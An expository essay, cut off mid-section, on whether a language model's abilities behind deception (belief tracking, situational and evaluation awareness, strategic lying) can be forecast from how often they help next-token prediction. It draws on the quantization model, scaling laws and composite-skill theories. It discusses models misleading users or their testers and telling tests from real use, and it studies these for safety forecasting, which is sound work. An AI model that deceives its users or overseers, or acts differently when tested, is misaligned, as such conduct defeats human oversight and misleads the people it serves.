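# Whether the abilities behind AI deception are learned in order of their frequency in training text

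## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn much of what they can do by predicting text. A capable enough model may learn to deceive in the process, which means telling a user or tester something false because their believing it serves some goal. Developers and regulators would like to know before training whether a model will have that ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists deception, theory of mind and situational awareness among the capabilities that could help an AI system slip out of human control. It adds that even developers often struggle to predict how and why a model acquires new capabilities.

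One theory suggests that someone could make the forecast from the training text alone. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that a model learns separate skills, starting with the most frequently useful ones. They remark that one could then forecast a future capability by estimating how often it would help prediction in the training text. They were writing about skills in general, such as arithmetic or continuing a numbered list, and whether the idea applies to deception is a separate question. On the rival view, each ability that deception draws on combines many smaller abilities, and it is hard to predict from any frequency count when they will all start working together.

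### Learning by prediction

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a common tokenizer cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training compares those probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make that token slightly more probable in that context.

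The usual measure of a model's error is the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. Measured in bits, the loss on a token is 1 if that probability was 1/2 and 10 if it was 1/1,024.

A model needs more than a grasp of style to predict text well. Michaud and colleagues point out that it must be able to add to continue "2534 + 7261 =", because there are far too many sums to memorise, and that it needs a good deal of physics to continue a conversation between two physicists. By the same reasoning, it needs some way of tracking who knows what to continue a story in which one character doesn't know something.

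This first and largest stage is pretraining. It produces a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on example answers and using reinforcement learning to reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they don't. A forecast from the pretraining text can only cover what pretraining contributes. This limit matters because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

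To find out when an ability appeared, researchers give the same test to a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model that the developer saved partway through training. The ability's onset is the amount of training data at which performance first passes a stated threshold. Onset can also be defined by model size, by comparing small models with large ones. The Pythia and Olmo 2 families of open models have published checkpoints, and Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) used them to follow theory of mind through training in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*.

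### Why average error is a poor guide to single abilities

As developers make models larger, the average loss falls along a regular curve, a power law. It has the form $L \propto N^{-\alpha}$, where $L$ is the loss, $N$ is the number of parameters and $\alpha$ is a small positive number. A similar formula holds for the amount of training data. If $\alpha$ is 0.08, which is about right for language models, ten times the parameters reduces the loss by roughly a sixth. This regularity is much of the reason forecasting looks feasible. A developer can train a few small models, fit a curve to their losses, and estimate the loss of a larger model before training it.

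Nobody can tell from the loss curve when a model acquires a particular ability. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model's average loss is 3 bits per token, and that tracking characters' beliefs helps on one token in 10,000 and saves 2 bits each time. A model that suddenly went from no belief tracking to perfect belief tracking would improve its average loss by 0.0002 bits, which is less than a hundredth of one per cent. Adding a tenth of one per cent more parameters would improve it slightly more. A model could therefore gain an ability that matters a great deal to safety all at once, with no visible change in the curve.

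The curve is also compatible with very different learning processes. Thousands of abilities might each appear abruptly, at different times, and add up to a smooth total, which is how Michaud and colleagues interpret it. Or each ability might improve gradually.

### Three abilities that deception draws on

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to others and to use these to predict their behaviour. For example, someone uses it when they see a colleague waiting outside an empty meeting room and conclude that she missed the email about the change of room. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) takes its definition from a 1978 article on whether chimpanzees have this ability. The name does not imply that anyone with the ability holds a scientific theory.

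Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its present circumstances, together with the ability to act on that knowledge. One part of it is evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use. A shop assistant shows something like both when he realises that a customer asking odd questions is an inspector from head office and becomes more attentive.

Definitions of situational awareness differ in how much they require. Under the definition in *Taken out of context* (2023), a model must know facts about how developers build models like it, be able to tell training inputs from testing inputs, and produce any output that this knowledge implies is best for it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) instead treats situational awareness as a spectrum from basic to advanced, and warns against confusing it with awareness as philosophers and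 psychologists use the word. The difference matters for forecasting because the onset of an ability that comes in degrees depends on which threshold someone picks.

Strategic misrepresentation is saying or implying something false to produce a false belief that serves a goal. For example, a man selling a car with a failing gearbox might tell the buyer that the car has never given him any trouble. He could also say something true, such as "It passed its inspection in March", expecting the buyer to conclude that the gearbox is fine.

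Many writers use "deception" more broadly than this. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, count any output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs, whatever its cause. In their example, a model tells a user that strong clinical evidence supports a supplement as a treatment for anxiety. The model may simply lack accurate information and produce a plausible sentence. It may have access to mixed or negative evidence but agree with the user anyway, because post-training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, which the false belief would serve. The sentence is identical in all three cases but strategic only in the last, so a count of false statements does not measure strategic misrepresentation. To call a falsehood strategic, Shi and colleagues require evidence that the system pursues an objective, that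 it represents misleading the listener as a way of advancing that objective, and that it selects the output for that reason.

The three abilities are connected. Keller and Eisenmann repeat an old argument from developmental psychology that no one can deliberately plant a false belief without understanding that other people can have false beliefs. The car seller has to take into account that the buyer doesn't know about the gearbox. To mislead its testers, a model also needs some understanding that it is a model being tested.

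### The wine in the garage

The standard test of theory of mind is the false belief task, which the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced for children in 1983. Rivière and colleagues give a version for language models. David and Marta buy wine for a party. At home David stores the wine in the garage, takes a drink from the fridge, and goes out again for snacks. While he is gone, Marta decides the wine would be better cold and moves it from the garage to the fridge. David comes back and wants to put out the wine. The passage ends mid-sentence, with either "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the".

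The right continuation is "garage", and an adult reader reaches it without noticing the several steps involved. The reader has to follow the wine from one place to the other and remember that Marta moved it while David was out. The reader must then infer that David doesn't know about the move, because he neither saw it nor heard about it. From then on, the reader has to keep track of both where the wine is and where David thinks it is, and answer according to what David thinks. The second ending also requires the everyday assumption that people look for things where they believe them to be.

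A model could answer "garage" with no notion of belief if it had merely learned that characters look for things where they left them. The test therefore includes a true belief version as a control. In this version, David is present and sees the move, so the right answer becomes "fridge" and the shortcut fails. To guard against cruder shortcuts, each passage mentions both places exactly twice (hence David's drink from the fridge), and the order of mention varies across versions, so a model gains nothing by always naming the first place or the last. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) uses 12 such stories in 16 versions each, 192 passages in all.

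To score the test, researchers take the probabilities that the model assigns to the two words and compute $\log_2(p(\text{garage})/p(\text{fridge}))$, so no conversation with the model is needed. If "garage" gets 0.30 and "fridge" gets 0.10, the result is about 1.6, and any positive number counts as correct when David was out. The test is a form of next-token prediction, which the model does throughout pretraining, so it is at least conceivable that ordinary stories teach the ability and that how often they require it is related to when it appears.

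### Being able to deceive and tending to deceive

A capability is what a model can do when someone asks or motivates it to, while a propensity is what it tends to do unprompted. *PropensityBench* (2025), a set of tests for dangerous behaviour, similarly distinguishes what models can do from what they would do. A person can easily have a capability without the matching propensity. For example, a good actor could lie convincingly to his friends but may never do it.

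Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, add that more of a capability never hurts performance on a task that needs it, whereas a propensity can be too strong or too weak. For example, people make bad decisions if they are extremely averse to risk or not averse to it at all. They also observe that a system with excellent communication skills but little tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks. Someone who saw only the failures might wrongly conclude that the system lacked the skills.

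The forecasting question is about capability. A model that has never lied to its users may be unable to deceive, or it may just not be inclined to. To find when the capability first appears, a researcher has to give the model a reason or an instruction to mislead and then see whether it can.

### How often a skill is useful

In the theory of Michaud and colleagues, frequency means use frequency, which is the share of next-token predictions in the training text on which having a given skill would lower the model's error. It is easy to confuse with a simpler measure, topic frequency, which is the share of the text that is about a subject. A keyword search gives a rough estimate of topic frequency but may give almost no information about use frequency.

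A text's topic does not reliably show whether predicting its words requires tracking what someone believes. In a detective novel that never uses the word "belief", an inspector might go upstairs, and the butler then moves a letter from the desk to the piano stool. A page later, the inspector comes down and makes straight for the desk. A model that tracks what the inspector knows has an advantage in predicting "desk". Such a novel may call for belief tracking on many of its lines, though grammar and vocabulary are enough to predict most individual tokens. An essay on the ethics of deception might be entirely about lying and never require the reader to work out what somebody falsely believes. For example, predicting "sin" in "Augustine held that every lie is a sin" requires some knowledge of Augustine.

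The gap could be even wider for situational awareness. Language models are a common topic on the web, but predicting an article about them takes knowledge of the topic and hardly ever requires the predictor to recognize that it is a language model itself.

Use frequency also depends on what else the model has learned. If the shortcut that characters look where they left things already gives the right word, belief tracking barely improves the prediction. The lines that count most are those where the shortcut fails, as it does when David watches Marta move the wine.

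### Where the two views part

The disagreement begins with whether each of the three abilities is a single skill. If theory of mind, for example, is a single skill, it has one use frequency, which might be enough for a forecast. But if it is a composite ability, meaning one that works only when several components work together, each component has its own frequency, and it isn't clear which one a forecaster should use.

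On the frequency view, the more often a skill helps, the sooner a model learns it. But some skills may be impossible to learn before others, however often they would be useful. Michaud and colleagues treat skills as independent in their model, but they note that a hierarchy of dependencies might be more realistic.

Someone who could forecast when a model learns each component of a composite ability would still have to forecast the joint onset, the point at which all the components first work in combination. A defender of the frequency view can reply that the ability should appear when the model learns its rarest component. Opponents doubt this because a model might have all the components for a long time before it uses them together.

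The last dispute is whether anyone can measure use frequency. The tokens on which belief tracking would help are not labeled in the training text. Researchers could use a model with the skill to identify them, but a forecaster needs the frequency before such a model exists.

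## The view that these are skills learned in order of frequency

The most precise version of the frequency view is the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues. They assume that a network's knowledge and skills come in indivisible pieces, called quanta, each of which the network has either learned or not learned. The name alludes to Max Planck's assumption in 1900 that energy comes in discrete chunks. A quantum can be as small as predicting "time" after "Once upon a", or it can be an algorithm, such as the one for continuing a numbered list.

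The model has three hypotheses:

1. Many prediction problems, including the prediction of text, break down into a list of quanta. How well a network performs depends only on which of them it has learned.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. A larger network, or one with more training data, gets further down the same list.
3. The use frequencies of the quanta, ranked from the most common to the rarest, follow a power law.

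A rare skill could be more useful than a common one if it saved many more bits each time it was used. Michaud and colleagues assume in their main derivation that every quantum saves the same amount per use, so a quantum's usefulness depends only on its frequency. They also work out a case in which rarer quanta save more, and the result is still close to a power law.

### From frequencies to a loss curve and an onset

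Let $p_k$ be the use frequency of the quantum with rank $k$. The power-law hypothesis is that

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)},$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number and $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the constant that makes all the frequencies add up to 1. If $\alpha$ is 0.4, a network has a use for the 100th quantum about 25 times less often than for the 10th.

Suppose that each prediction depends on exactly one quantum (Michaud and colleagues call such predictions monogenic). The loss on a token is $b$ if the network lacks the relevant quantum and $a$ if it has it. A network that has learned the first $n$ quanta then has an average loss of

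$$L_n = a\sum_{k \le n} p_k + b\sum_{k>n} p_k = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k.$$

The last sum is the share of tokens that depend on a quantum the network has yet to learn. Replacing the sum with an integral gives

$$L_n - a \approx \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\, n^{-\alpha}.$$

So the loss that training could still remove shrinks as $n^{-\alpha}$. When $\alpha$ is 0.4, a network that has learned ten times as many quanta has about 40% as much of this loss left.

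If each quantum takes up $C$ parameters, a network with $N$ parameters can learn $N/C$ quanta. The removable loss then falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, the same form as the power law that developers observe when they make models larger.

For data, Michaud and colleagues assume that a network needs to see some fixed number of examples, $\tau$, in which a quantum is useful before it learns that quantum. A training text of $D$ tokens contains about $D \cdot p_k$ such examples, so the network learns quantum $k$ when

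$$D \cdot p_k = \tau, \quad\text{or}\quad D = \frac{\tau}{p_k}.$$

A quantum's onset is the amount of text the network needs to learn it, and halving the quantum's frequency doubles that amount. Substituting the power law for $p_k$ shows that the rarest quantum a network can learn from $D$ tokens has a rank proportional to $(D/\tau)^{1/(\alpha+1)}$. The removable loss therefore falls as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. This means the exponent for data should be a little smaller than the exponent for parameters, and anyone who knows one can calculate the other.

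A fixed threshold makes most sense when a network trains on the same limited text many times. Language models usually train on most of their text only once. In that case, Michaud and colleagues suggest, a rarer quantum produces a proportionally weaker training signal, so the number of steps needed to learn it is proportional to $1/p_k$. This leads to the same exponent.

### A test on 500 puzzles

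To see whether real networks could learn this way, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset in which they controlled how often each puzzle appeared. Each input was a string of 100 random bits and a label specifying one of 500 puzzles. Each puzzle asked whether the number of 1s in its own three positions, such as 4, 31 and 88, was odd or even. The network had to learn each puzzle's positions from examples. With $\alpha$ set to 0.4, the most common puzzle appeared about 6,000 times as often as the rarest.

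On any one puzzle, a network made no visible progress at first, and then its loss fell quickly. These drops came at different times, roughly from the most frequent puzzle to the least, and the average loss over all 500 puzzles fell smoothly. Michaud and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared networks of different sizes or with different amounts of training data. Networks failed at each puzzle below a rough scale and succeeded above it, though the pattern was noisier for network size.

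Learning time increased slightly less with rarity than the theory predicts. It grew as $p_k^{-0.81}$ instead of $p_k^{-1}$, so a puzzle that was ten times rarer took about 6.5 times as long to learn, rather than ten times.

In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) ran a similar test with 64 equally difficult puzzles and got a similar result. The rank correlation between a puzzle's frequency and when the network learned it was −0.80, where −1 would mean that the network learned the puzzles exactly from most to least frequent. The average loss also fell 22.6 times more gradually than the loss on a typical puzzle.

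These experiments show that the mechanism is possible. They are weaker evidence about language, because the experimenters made the puzzles separate, equally hard and unrelated, and the skills behind text prediction may have none of these properties.

### Turning a frequency into a forecast

Michaud and colleagues remark that one could forecast a capability from its use frequency. This follows from $D = \tau/p_k$. They don't spell out a procedure, but a forecaster could calibrate $\tau$ using a skill whose frequency and onset are both known, estimate the frequency of the skill of interest, and divide $\tau$ by that frequency.

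As an example with invented numbers, suppose that checkpoints of an existing model show that it learned to continue lists of Roman numerals after 2 billion tokens, and that this skill helps on one token in 2 million. The model had seen about 1,000 useful examples by then, so $\tau$ is 1,000. If belief tracking helps on one token in 10 million, its onset should come at 1,000 × 10 million tokens, or 10 billion.

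An error in the estimated frequency changes the predicted onset by the same factor. If belief tracking helps on one token in a million, the onset is at 1 billion tokens, and if it helps on one in 100 million, the onset is at 100 billion. Whether such an error matters depends on how much text the developer plans to use. The Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, so they would acquire the skill in either case. But if the true frequency were one in a billion, the onset would be at a trillion tokens. The Pythia models would then not acquire the skill, while Olmo 3 7B, an open model trained on 5.9 trillion tokens according to *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026), would pass the onset early in its training.

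The order in which two skills will appear is easier to forecast, because the threshold $\tau$ cancels out. If one skill is useful five times as often as another, it should appear after a fifth as much text.

The forecast also assumes that the network has enough capacity to learn the skill. In the quantization model, a small network fills its capacity with more common quanta and never learns the rarer ones, however much text it is trained on. So $\tau/p_k$ is the earliest point at which the skill could appear.

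### The case for applying this to deception

There is a reasonable case for extending Michaud and colleagues' account to theory of mind, situational awareness and strategic misrepresentation, though they do not do so.

Much writing is about people who know different things. In a farce, characters act on false beliefs for much of the plot. Gossip often involves differences in knowledge too. If a message begins "Don't tell Anna, but", the rest of the conversation will probably depend on what Anna hasn't heard. In a negotiation, a buyer's next offer depends on what she thinks the seller will accept, which may be far from what he would accept. In a court transcript, a lawyer may ask a witness where he was on Friday night when he doesn't know that she already has his phone records. A reader who has lost track of that will find her next few questions hard to predict.

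Belief tracking can be common even if each of these kinds of text is rare. If the same quantum helps with all of them, its use frequency is the sum of its uses in each. Minniti and colleagues give a reason to expect a network to benefit from this sum. In their derivation, all the examples that need the same missing computation push the network's parameters in the same direction, so the push grows with the total number of examples, whether they come from novels or court records.

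Training on text also rewards skill at lying, because predicting a liar's next words requires working out what the liar is trying to achieve. In *Othello*, Iago tells Othello that he has seen Cassio wipe his beard with Desdemona's handkerchief, though Iago has the handkerchief himself at that moment. A model that tracked what Iago wanted Othello to believe would assign the line a much higher probability than a model that tracked only the facts of the scene.

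The case is harder to make for situational awareness. The best candidates for text that could teach it are probably web pages that reproduce conversations with chatbots. A model can predict the chatbot's replies more easily if it has learned what language models are like, for example that they have never eaten at a restaurant and may have no information about last week's news. But as with articles about language models, a model can predict these pages without applying this knowledge to itself.

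If the extension is right, researchers should find that belief tracking appears before strategic misrepresentation, because every strategic lie requires some belief tracking and much belief tracking doesn't involve lying. They should also find that the onset of situational awareness depends on when the developer collected the training text. The web had very few chatbot conversations in 2015 and has a great many now, so a model trained on recent text should need less of it to develop situational awareness.

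All of this assumes that each ability is one quantum. The definition allows this, since a quantum can be a whole algorithm, but a quantum must also be indivisible.

### Whether learning is discrete or smooth

Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete units, which they call quanta. Their results on language models are mixed. They measured the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. If every token depended on one quantum, and every quantum saved the same amount of loss, the losses would cluster around two values, one for tokens whose quantum the model had learned and one for the rest. They found a large cluster near zero but no second one.

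They also looked at how the loss on single tokens changed with model size. On some tokens it dropped abruptly at a particular size, but more often it improved at several sizes. They explain this by saying that most tokens are "polygenic", meaning that they depend on many quanta, which a model learns at different points. They acknowledge that smooth learning might be a simpler explanation. Even the abrupt drops could be noise, since they had only one training run for each size. In an interview titled *eric michaud on the quantization model of neural scaling*, Michaud said, "Who knows whether this is even the right model".

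Sceptics can also point out that a scoring rule can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. Gokhale (2023), in *The Semantic Landscape Paradigm for Neural Networks*, attributes this argument to Schaeffer and colleagues and describes it as one side of the dispute at the time. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit number, and its chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 80% to 95%. Its chance of getting the whole number right rises from about 11% to about 60%, a much larger increase. The false belief task has a similar problem if researchers count only right and wrong answers. A model goes from failing to passing the story about David's wine as soon as "garage" becomes slightly more probable than "fridge", even if the two probabilities have been converging for a long time.

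Averages can also hide real jumps. Minniti and colleagues cite work by Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), who divided a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that didn't show in the mean. They also cite induction heads, small mechanisms that help a model continue patterns from earlier in the text. When induction heads form, the model's ability to learn from its context jumps. So at least some learning in real language models is abrupt. Minniti and colleagues caution that a jump on a task doesn't show whether the model has learned one reusable computation or several at once, and this caution applies to any test of deception.

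Gokhale instead describes training as movement between complete algorithms, where the network replaces its current way of making predictions with a better one. A larger network has more algorithms available to it, and a new ability can appear suddenly when it finds a path to an algorithm it couldn't reach before. A large network might therefore solve the same problems as a small one in a completely different way, rather than just having learned more skills from the same list. Michaud and colleagues accept that scaling could work this way. That would undermine the forecast more than smooth learning would, because a skill would no longer have a fixed place in a list ordered by frequency.

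Smooth learning would weaken this view less, because a network could still improve faster at the things it practises more often, and a forecaster could still estimate when it will pass a given score. The difference would matter most to people testing the model. If belief tracking improves gradually and reaches the chosen score at 10 billion tokens, a checkpoint from 8 billion tokens should already show signs of it, whereas that checkpoint may show none if the ability appears all at once.

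### Skills with prerequisites and skills that are hard to learn

The derivation doesn't account for some skills being prerequisites for others, a limitation that Michaud and colleagues acknowledge and that *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) also points out. One possible reply is that prerequisites are usually more common than the skills that need them. A model has to use grammar in nearly every sentence but has to track a character's beliefs in only a few, so it would learn grammar first whether the cause was frequency or dependence.

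The derivation's assumption that every quantum requires the same number of parameters and the same threshold of examples is harder to defend. It seems very unlikely that a network needs as many examples to learn that "time" follows "Once upon a" as it needs to learn to track beliefs. If belief tracking helped on one token in 10,000 and 1,000 examples were enough, a model would have the ability after training on 10 million tokens, or roughly a hundred novels.

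Later versions of the theory drop this assumption. Merrill and colleagues restate the quantization model so that each task has its own threshold and its own number of parameters required. Minniti and colleagues derive a formula in which the time to learn a quantum is proportional to its difficulty divided by its frequency. A skill ten times as common as another and ten times as hard should therefore appear at about the same time. In their formula, difficulty also depends on what the network has already learned.

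These changes make the theory more plausible, but they also make it harder to forecast when a model will learn a skill. The threshold of 1,000 examples used above came from Roman numerals. If belief tracking takes a hundred times as many examples, a model would learn it after a trillion tokens rather than 10 billion. A forecaster would need to estimate a skill's difficulty as well as its frequency, and it isn't obvious how to estimate the difficulty of a skill that no model has learned yet.

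Merrill and colleagues add that difficulty can depend on a network's design. Transformers, the standard design for language models, cannot reliably do certain tasks that require updating a record step by step. In the extended theory, a network that can't express a task exactly may still approximate it by memorizing many common cases, which takes more parameters and more examples. Following who was in the room each time somebody moved the wine looks a bit like such a task. If it is one, two networks with different designs could read the same text and learn to track beliefs at different times. This is speculative, because Merrill and colleagues study formal problems such as executing code.

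### What has happened to the scaling law

The best-known argument for the quantization model is that it explains the power laws in the average loss. In 2023, Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from earlier studies and found them too messy to confirm or refute the predicted relation between the exponents for parameters and data. Merrill and colleagues have since fitted exponents for a transformer, a recurrent network (which reads text in order and carries a running summary) and a hybrid of the two. The last column of the table shows the data exponent the model predicts, $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$, where $\alpha$ is the exponent they found for parameters.

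| Design | Fitted exponent for parameters | Fitted exponent for data | Exponent for data that the theory implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.201 |
| Hybrid | 0.226 | 0.219 | 0.184 |
| Recurrent | 0.183 | 0.227 | 0.155 |

The match is good for the transformer and poor for the recurrent network, whose data exponent is larger than its parameter exponent when it should be smaller. These fits are too uncertain for Merrill and colleagues to tell the three designs' exponents apart. For their main comparison, they set both exponents to 0.22, although the two can't be equal under the quantization model.

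The theory does better in Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, who trained models repeatedly on a small amount of text. The standard formula for loss, known as the Chinchilla law, adds one term for model size and another for data. It implies that extra text reduces the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. In their experiments, larger models benefited more. They compared the Chinchilla law with a formula that Michaud derived from the quantization model in 2026:

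$$L = E + \left(\frac{A}{N} + \frac{B}{U^{1/(1+\alpha)}}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $U$ is the number of unique tokens and $E$, $A$ and $B$ are constants. Its typical error was 0.013, against 0.027 for the Chinchilla law, even though it has one fewer constant to adjust.

Xu and colleagues then added a constant that controls how sharply the limit on learning switches from model size to data. This version, SoftQ, reduced the error to 0.008. When they fitted it only to models trained on fewer than 400 million tokens, it also gave the best predictions for models trained on 400 million. Their largest model had 1.4 billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether the result holds for much larger ones.

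Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, question whether the power law in the loss comes from the frequencies of skills. They argue that the exponents follow from how language models work. In their account, the loss falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time because of softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. It falls in inverse proportion to the network's width because the network must represent more features than it has dimensions, and in inverse proportion to its depth because the layers average out one another's errors. They argue that the frequencies of skills mainly affect the constants that multiply these terms. Their formula fits the Pythia and Chinchilla models well. However, the exponents that Merrill and colleagues found are all well below the one third that Liu and Gore expect for both data and model size, so their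 account doesn't fit all the results either.

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) also gives evidence that scaling laws don't require a power law in the data. In one experiment, transformers learned to predict random walks on graphs, where each step goes from one point to a connected one. Their loss followed a scaling law even when the data contained no power law.

Two other papers trace the scaling law to the statistics of text without assuming quanta, the separate skills that models are supposed to learn. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) starts from word frequencies, and *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) starts from two measurable properties of language. If either is right, the text could produce the scaling law whether or not models learn separate skills.

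The forecasting recipe could still work under any of these outcomes. It requires a skill to have a frequency and a threshold. The frequencies of all skills have to follow a power law only to explain the loss curve. A formula can also fit the loss curve very well and still mispredict when a model learns a particular skill. To find out whether frequency predicts when a skill is learned, researchers have to measure both for skills that language models actually learn.

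## The view that these are compositions of many abilities

Most tokens in the Pythia results seem to be polygenic, which makes forecasting harder than the simplest version of the quantization model suggests. Michaud and colleagues took the term from genetics, where cystic fibrosis is monogenic because it depends on one gene, and height is polygenic because it depends on many. Predictions likewise range from using only a few quanta to using many.

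The last word of the story about David's wine is probably polygenic, meaning that several skills help to predict it. A model gets slightly better at predicting "garage" once it learns that a noun can follow "in the". It improves again when it learns that places mentioned earlier in a story tend to come up again, and again when it can track what David knows. These skills have very different use frequencies, so the improvements come at different points in training.

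The forecasting recipe therefore cannot rely on one frequency. The onset formula gives a date for each quantum, but a forecaster also has to know which quanta the task depends on and how much each one contributes. Michaud and colleagues expect performance on a task to improve gradually if its quanta are learned far apart and sharply if they are learned close together, so a forecaster needs the list of quanta even to predict whether there will be a jump.

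Polygenic predictions in this sense are still easier to handle than composite abilities, because the contributions add up and each quantum reduces the loss somewhat even if the model lacks the others. A composite ability works only when its components work together. Knowing what a buyer has noticed about a car doesn't help a model lie to her if it can't think of a false claim she would believe. The Pythia result is good evidence that predicting text usually draws on several skills, but it doesn't show that the skills combine in this stricter way.

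### When every component has to work

Suppose, for illustration, that lying about the failing gearbox has five components. The model must remember the fault, keep track of what the buyer has noticed, find a claim that would reassure her, check the claim against what she knows, and stick to it when she asks a follow-up question. If each component succeeds with probability $r$, independently of the others, the whole lie succeeds with probability $r^5$.

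| Reliability of each component | Chance that all five work |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 |

The second improvement in reliability is half the size of the first but raises the success rate about one and a half times as much. As with the ten-digit number, steady progress on the parts would look like a sudden rise to someone who tested only the finished lie.

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, found this pattern in small image generators. They trained the models on pictures of simple objects that varied in shape, colour and size, but left out some combinations, such as a small blue triangle. The models suddenly became able to draw the missing combinations after making progress on shape, colour and size separately. When a colour or size was rare in the training pictures, the models took considerably longer to learn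 new combinations that used it. Some of the suddenness comes from the scoring, because the researchers calculated accuracy by multiplying the probabilities that the shape, colour and size were each right.

The product rule concerns how well a composite works. A bottleneck rule concerns when it can first appear. If every component is necessary, the joint onset can't come before the latest component's onset:

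$$D_{\text{joint}} \ge \max_i \frac{\tau_i}{p_i}.$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the first four components of the lie have onsets at 2, 5, 10 and 40 billion tokens. A forecaster who lists only these four will expect the lie at 40 billion tokens or soon after. If the lie also requires sticking to the claim, which the forecaster left out, and that component has its onset at 900 billion tokens, the forecast is more than twenty times too early.

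An omission like this at least errs on the safe side. Listing a component that the model doesn't need is more dangerous, because the forecast may then predict deception too late. For example, a model might fool the buyer by repeating stock phrases from used-car adverts, without tracking her beliefs. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, the rule that composite tasks emerge no earlier than their components held for 54 of 76 composite tasks.

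People who think of deception as a composite of abilities can draw opposite conclusions from this. Some infer that composites are predictable from their parts. Others infer that it is hard to predict when the parts will first work together, even for someone who knows when the model learned each one.

### A theory of random combinations

Arora and Goyal (2023) make the most developed argument for the first camp in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*. They imagine a graph with skills on one side and short texts on the other, where a line connects a skill to a text if a reader needs that skill to understand it. In one of their examples, taken from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". To work out who "they" are, a reader needs to be able to resolve pronouns, understand what "because" implies,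 and know something about councils and demonstrations.

They measure understanding with multiple-choice questions, such as "Who feared violence?" A model's competence on a skill is its success rate on questions about texts that need the skill. Its competence on a group of skills, which they call a tuple, is its success rate on questions about texts that need all of them.

The theory's two main assumptions are that each text requires a random selection of skills, and that mistakes on the questions closely track the part of the loss that better understanding could remove. The rest of the loss exists because nobody can predict text perfectly. According to the scaling laws, making both the model and its training text ten times larger roughly halves the removable part.

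Random selection limits how a model's mistakes can be distributed across skills. A model could make all its mistakes on texts that need one particular skill, but those texts also need other skills, chosen at random, so the mistakes can't be concentrated on many skills at once. Arora and Goyal use random graph theory to derive guarantees of the form "at least 80% of skills have mistakes on at most 16% of their texts".

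They then extend the guarantee to combinations of skills by joining texts together. Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10% of texts, and a model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text, makes mistakes on 5%. If the texts are joined in random pairs, the smaller model will make a mistake on about 20% of the pairs. The larger model will do so on about 10%, which is the smaller model's rate for single texts. Each joined text draws on random pairs of skills, so the guarantee that held for single skills now holds for pairs. Another tenfold increase extends it to groups of four, and another to groups of eight.

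Most of these combinations would be new to the model. In Arora and Goyal's illustration, there are 10,000 basic skills, and a model trained on 10 billion tokens is good at them individually. A larger model trained on 10 trillion tokens should be about as good at most groups of eight skills. There are around $10^{32}$ such groups if order counts, far more than the training text could contain.

If deception fitted the theory, a forecaster could estimate the scale at which a model could combine its components. Going from one component to five takes a little over two doublings of group size, so a model that could only just use each component alone should be able to combine all five when the model and its training text are each about 200 times larger. It might do so sooner, because the theory only gives a minimum for the model's ability.

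However, the guarantee covers most combinations without identifying which ones. A model could be competent on 99% of five-skill groups and lack the one it needs to lie to a car buyer. Arora and Goyal accept that a model may never learn many skills and combinations. They also say the theory can't be used to predict how quickly the loss falls on a particular kind of text, such as fiction or code. Some kinds of text probably matter much more for deception than others. Frequency still matters, since models tend to learn combinations of common skills sooner.

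### The Skill-Mix tests

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models can combine skills. It uses 101 language skills that have Wikipedia entries or listings, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 fairly uncommon topics, such as sewing. Each question gives a model a random topic and a random set of skills, and asks for a short text that shows all the skills in fewer sentences than there are skills. One question asked for four skills, including self-serving bias, on the topic of duelling. GPT-4 wrote a boast by a duellist who could lose only because of "an uneven battlefield, not my inadequacy". When Yu and colleagues tried some four-skill questions themselves, they took over seven minutes per question on average.

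GPT-4 also graded the answers. To get full marks, an answer had to show every skill, stay on topic, be an acceptable length and make sense. The models are old, but the gap between the two scores is still informative.

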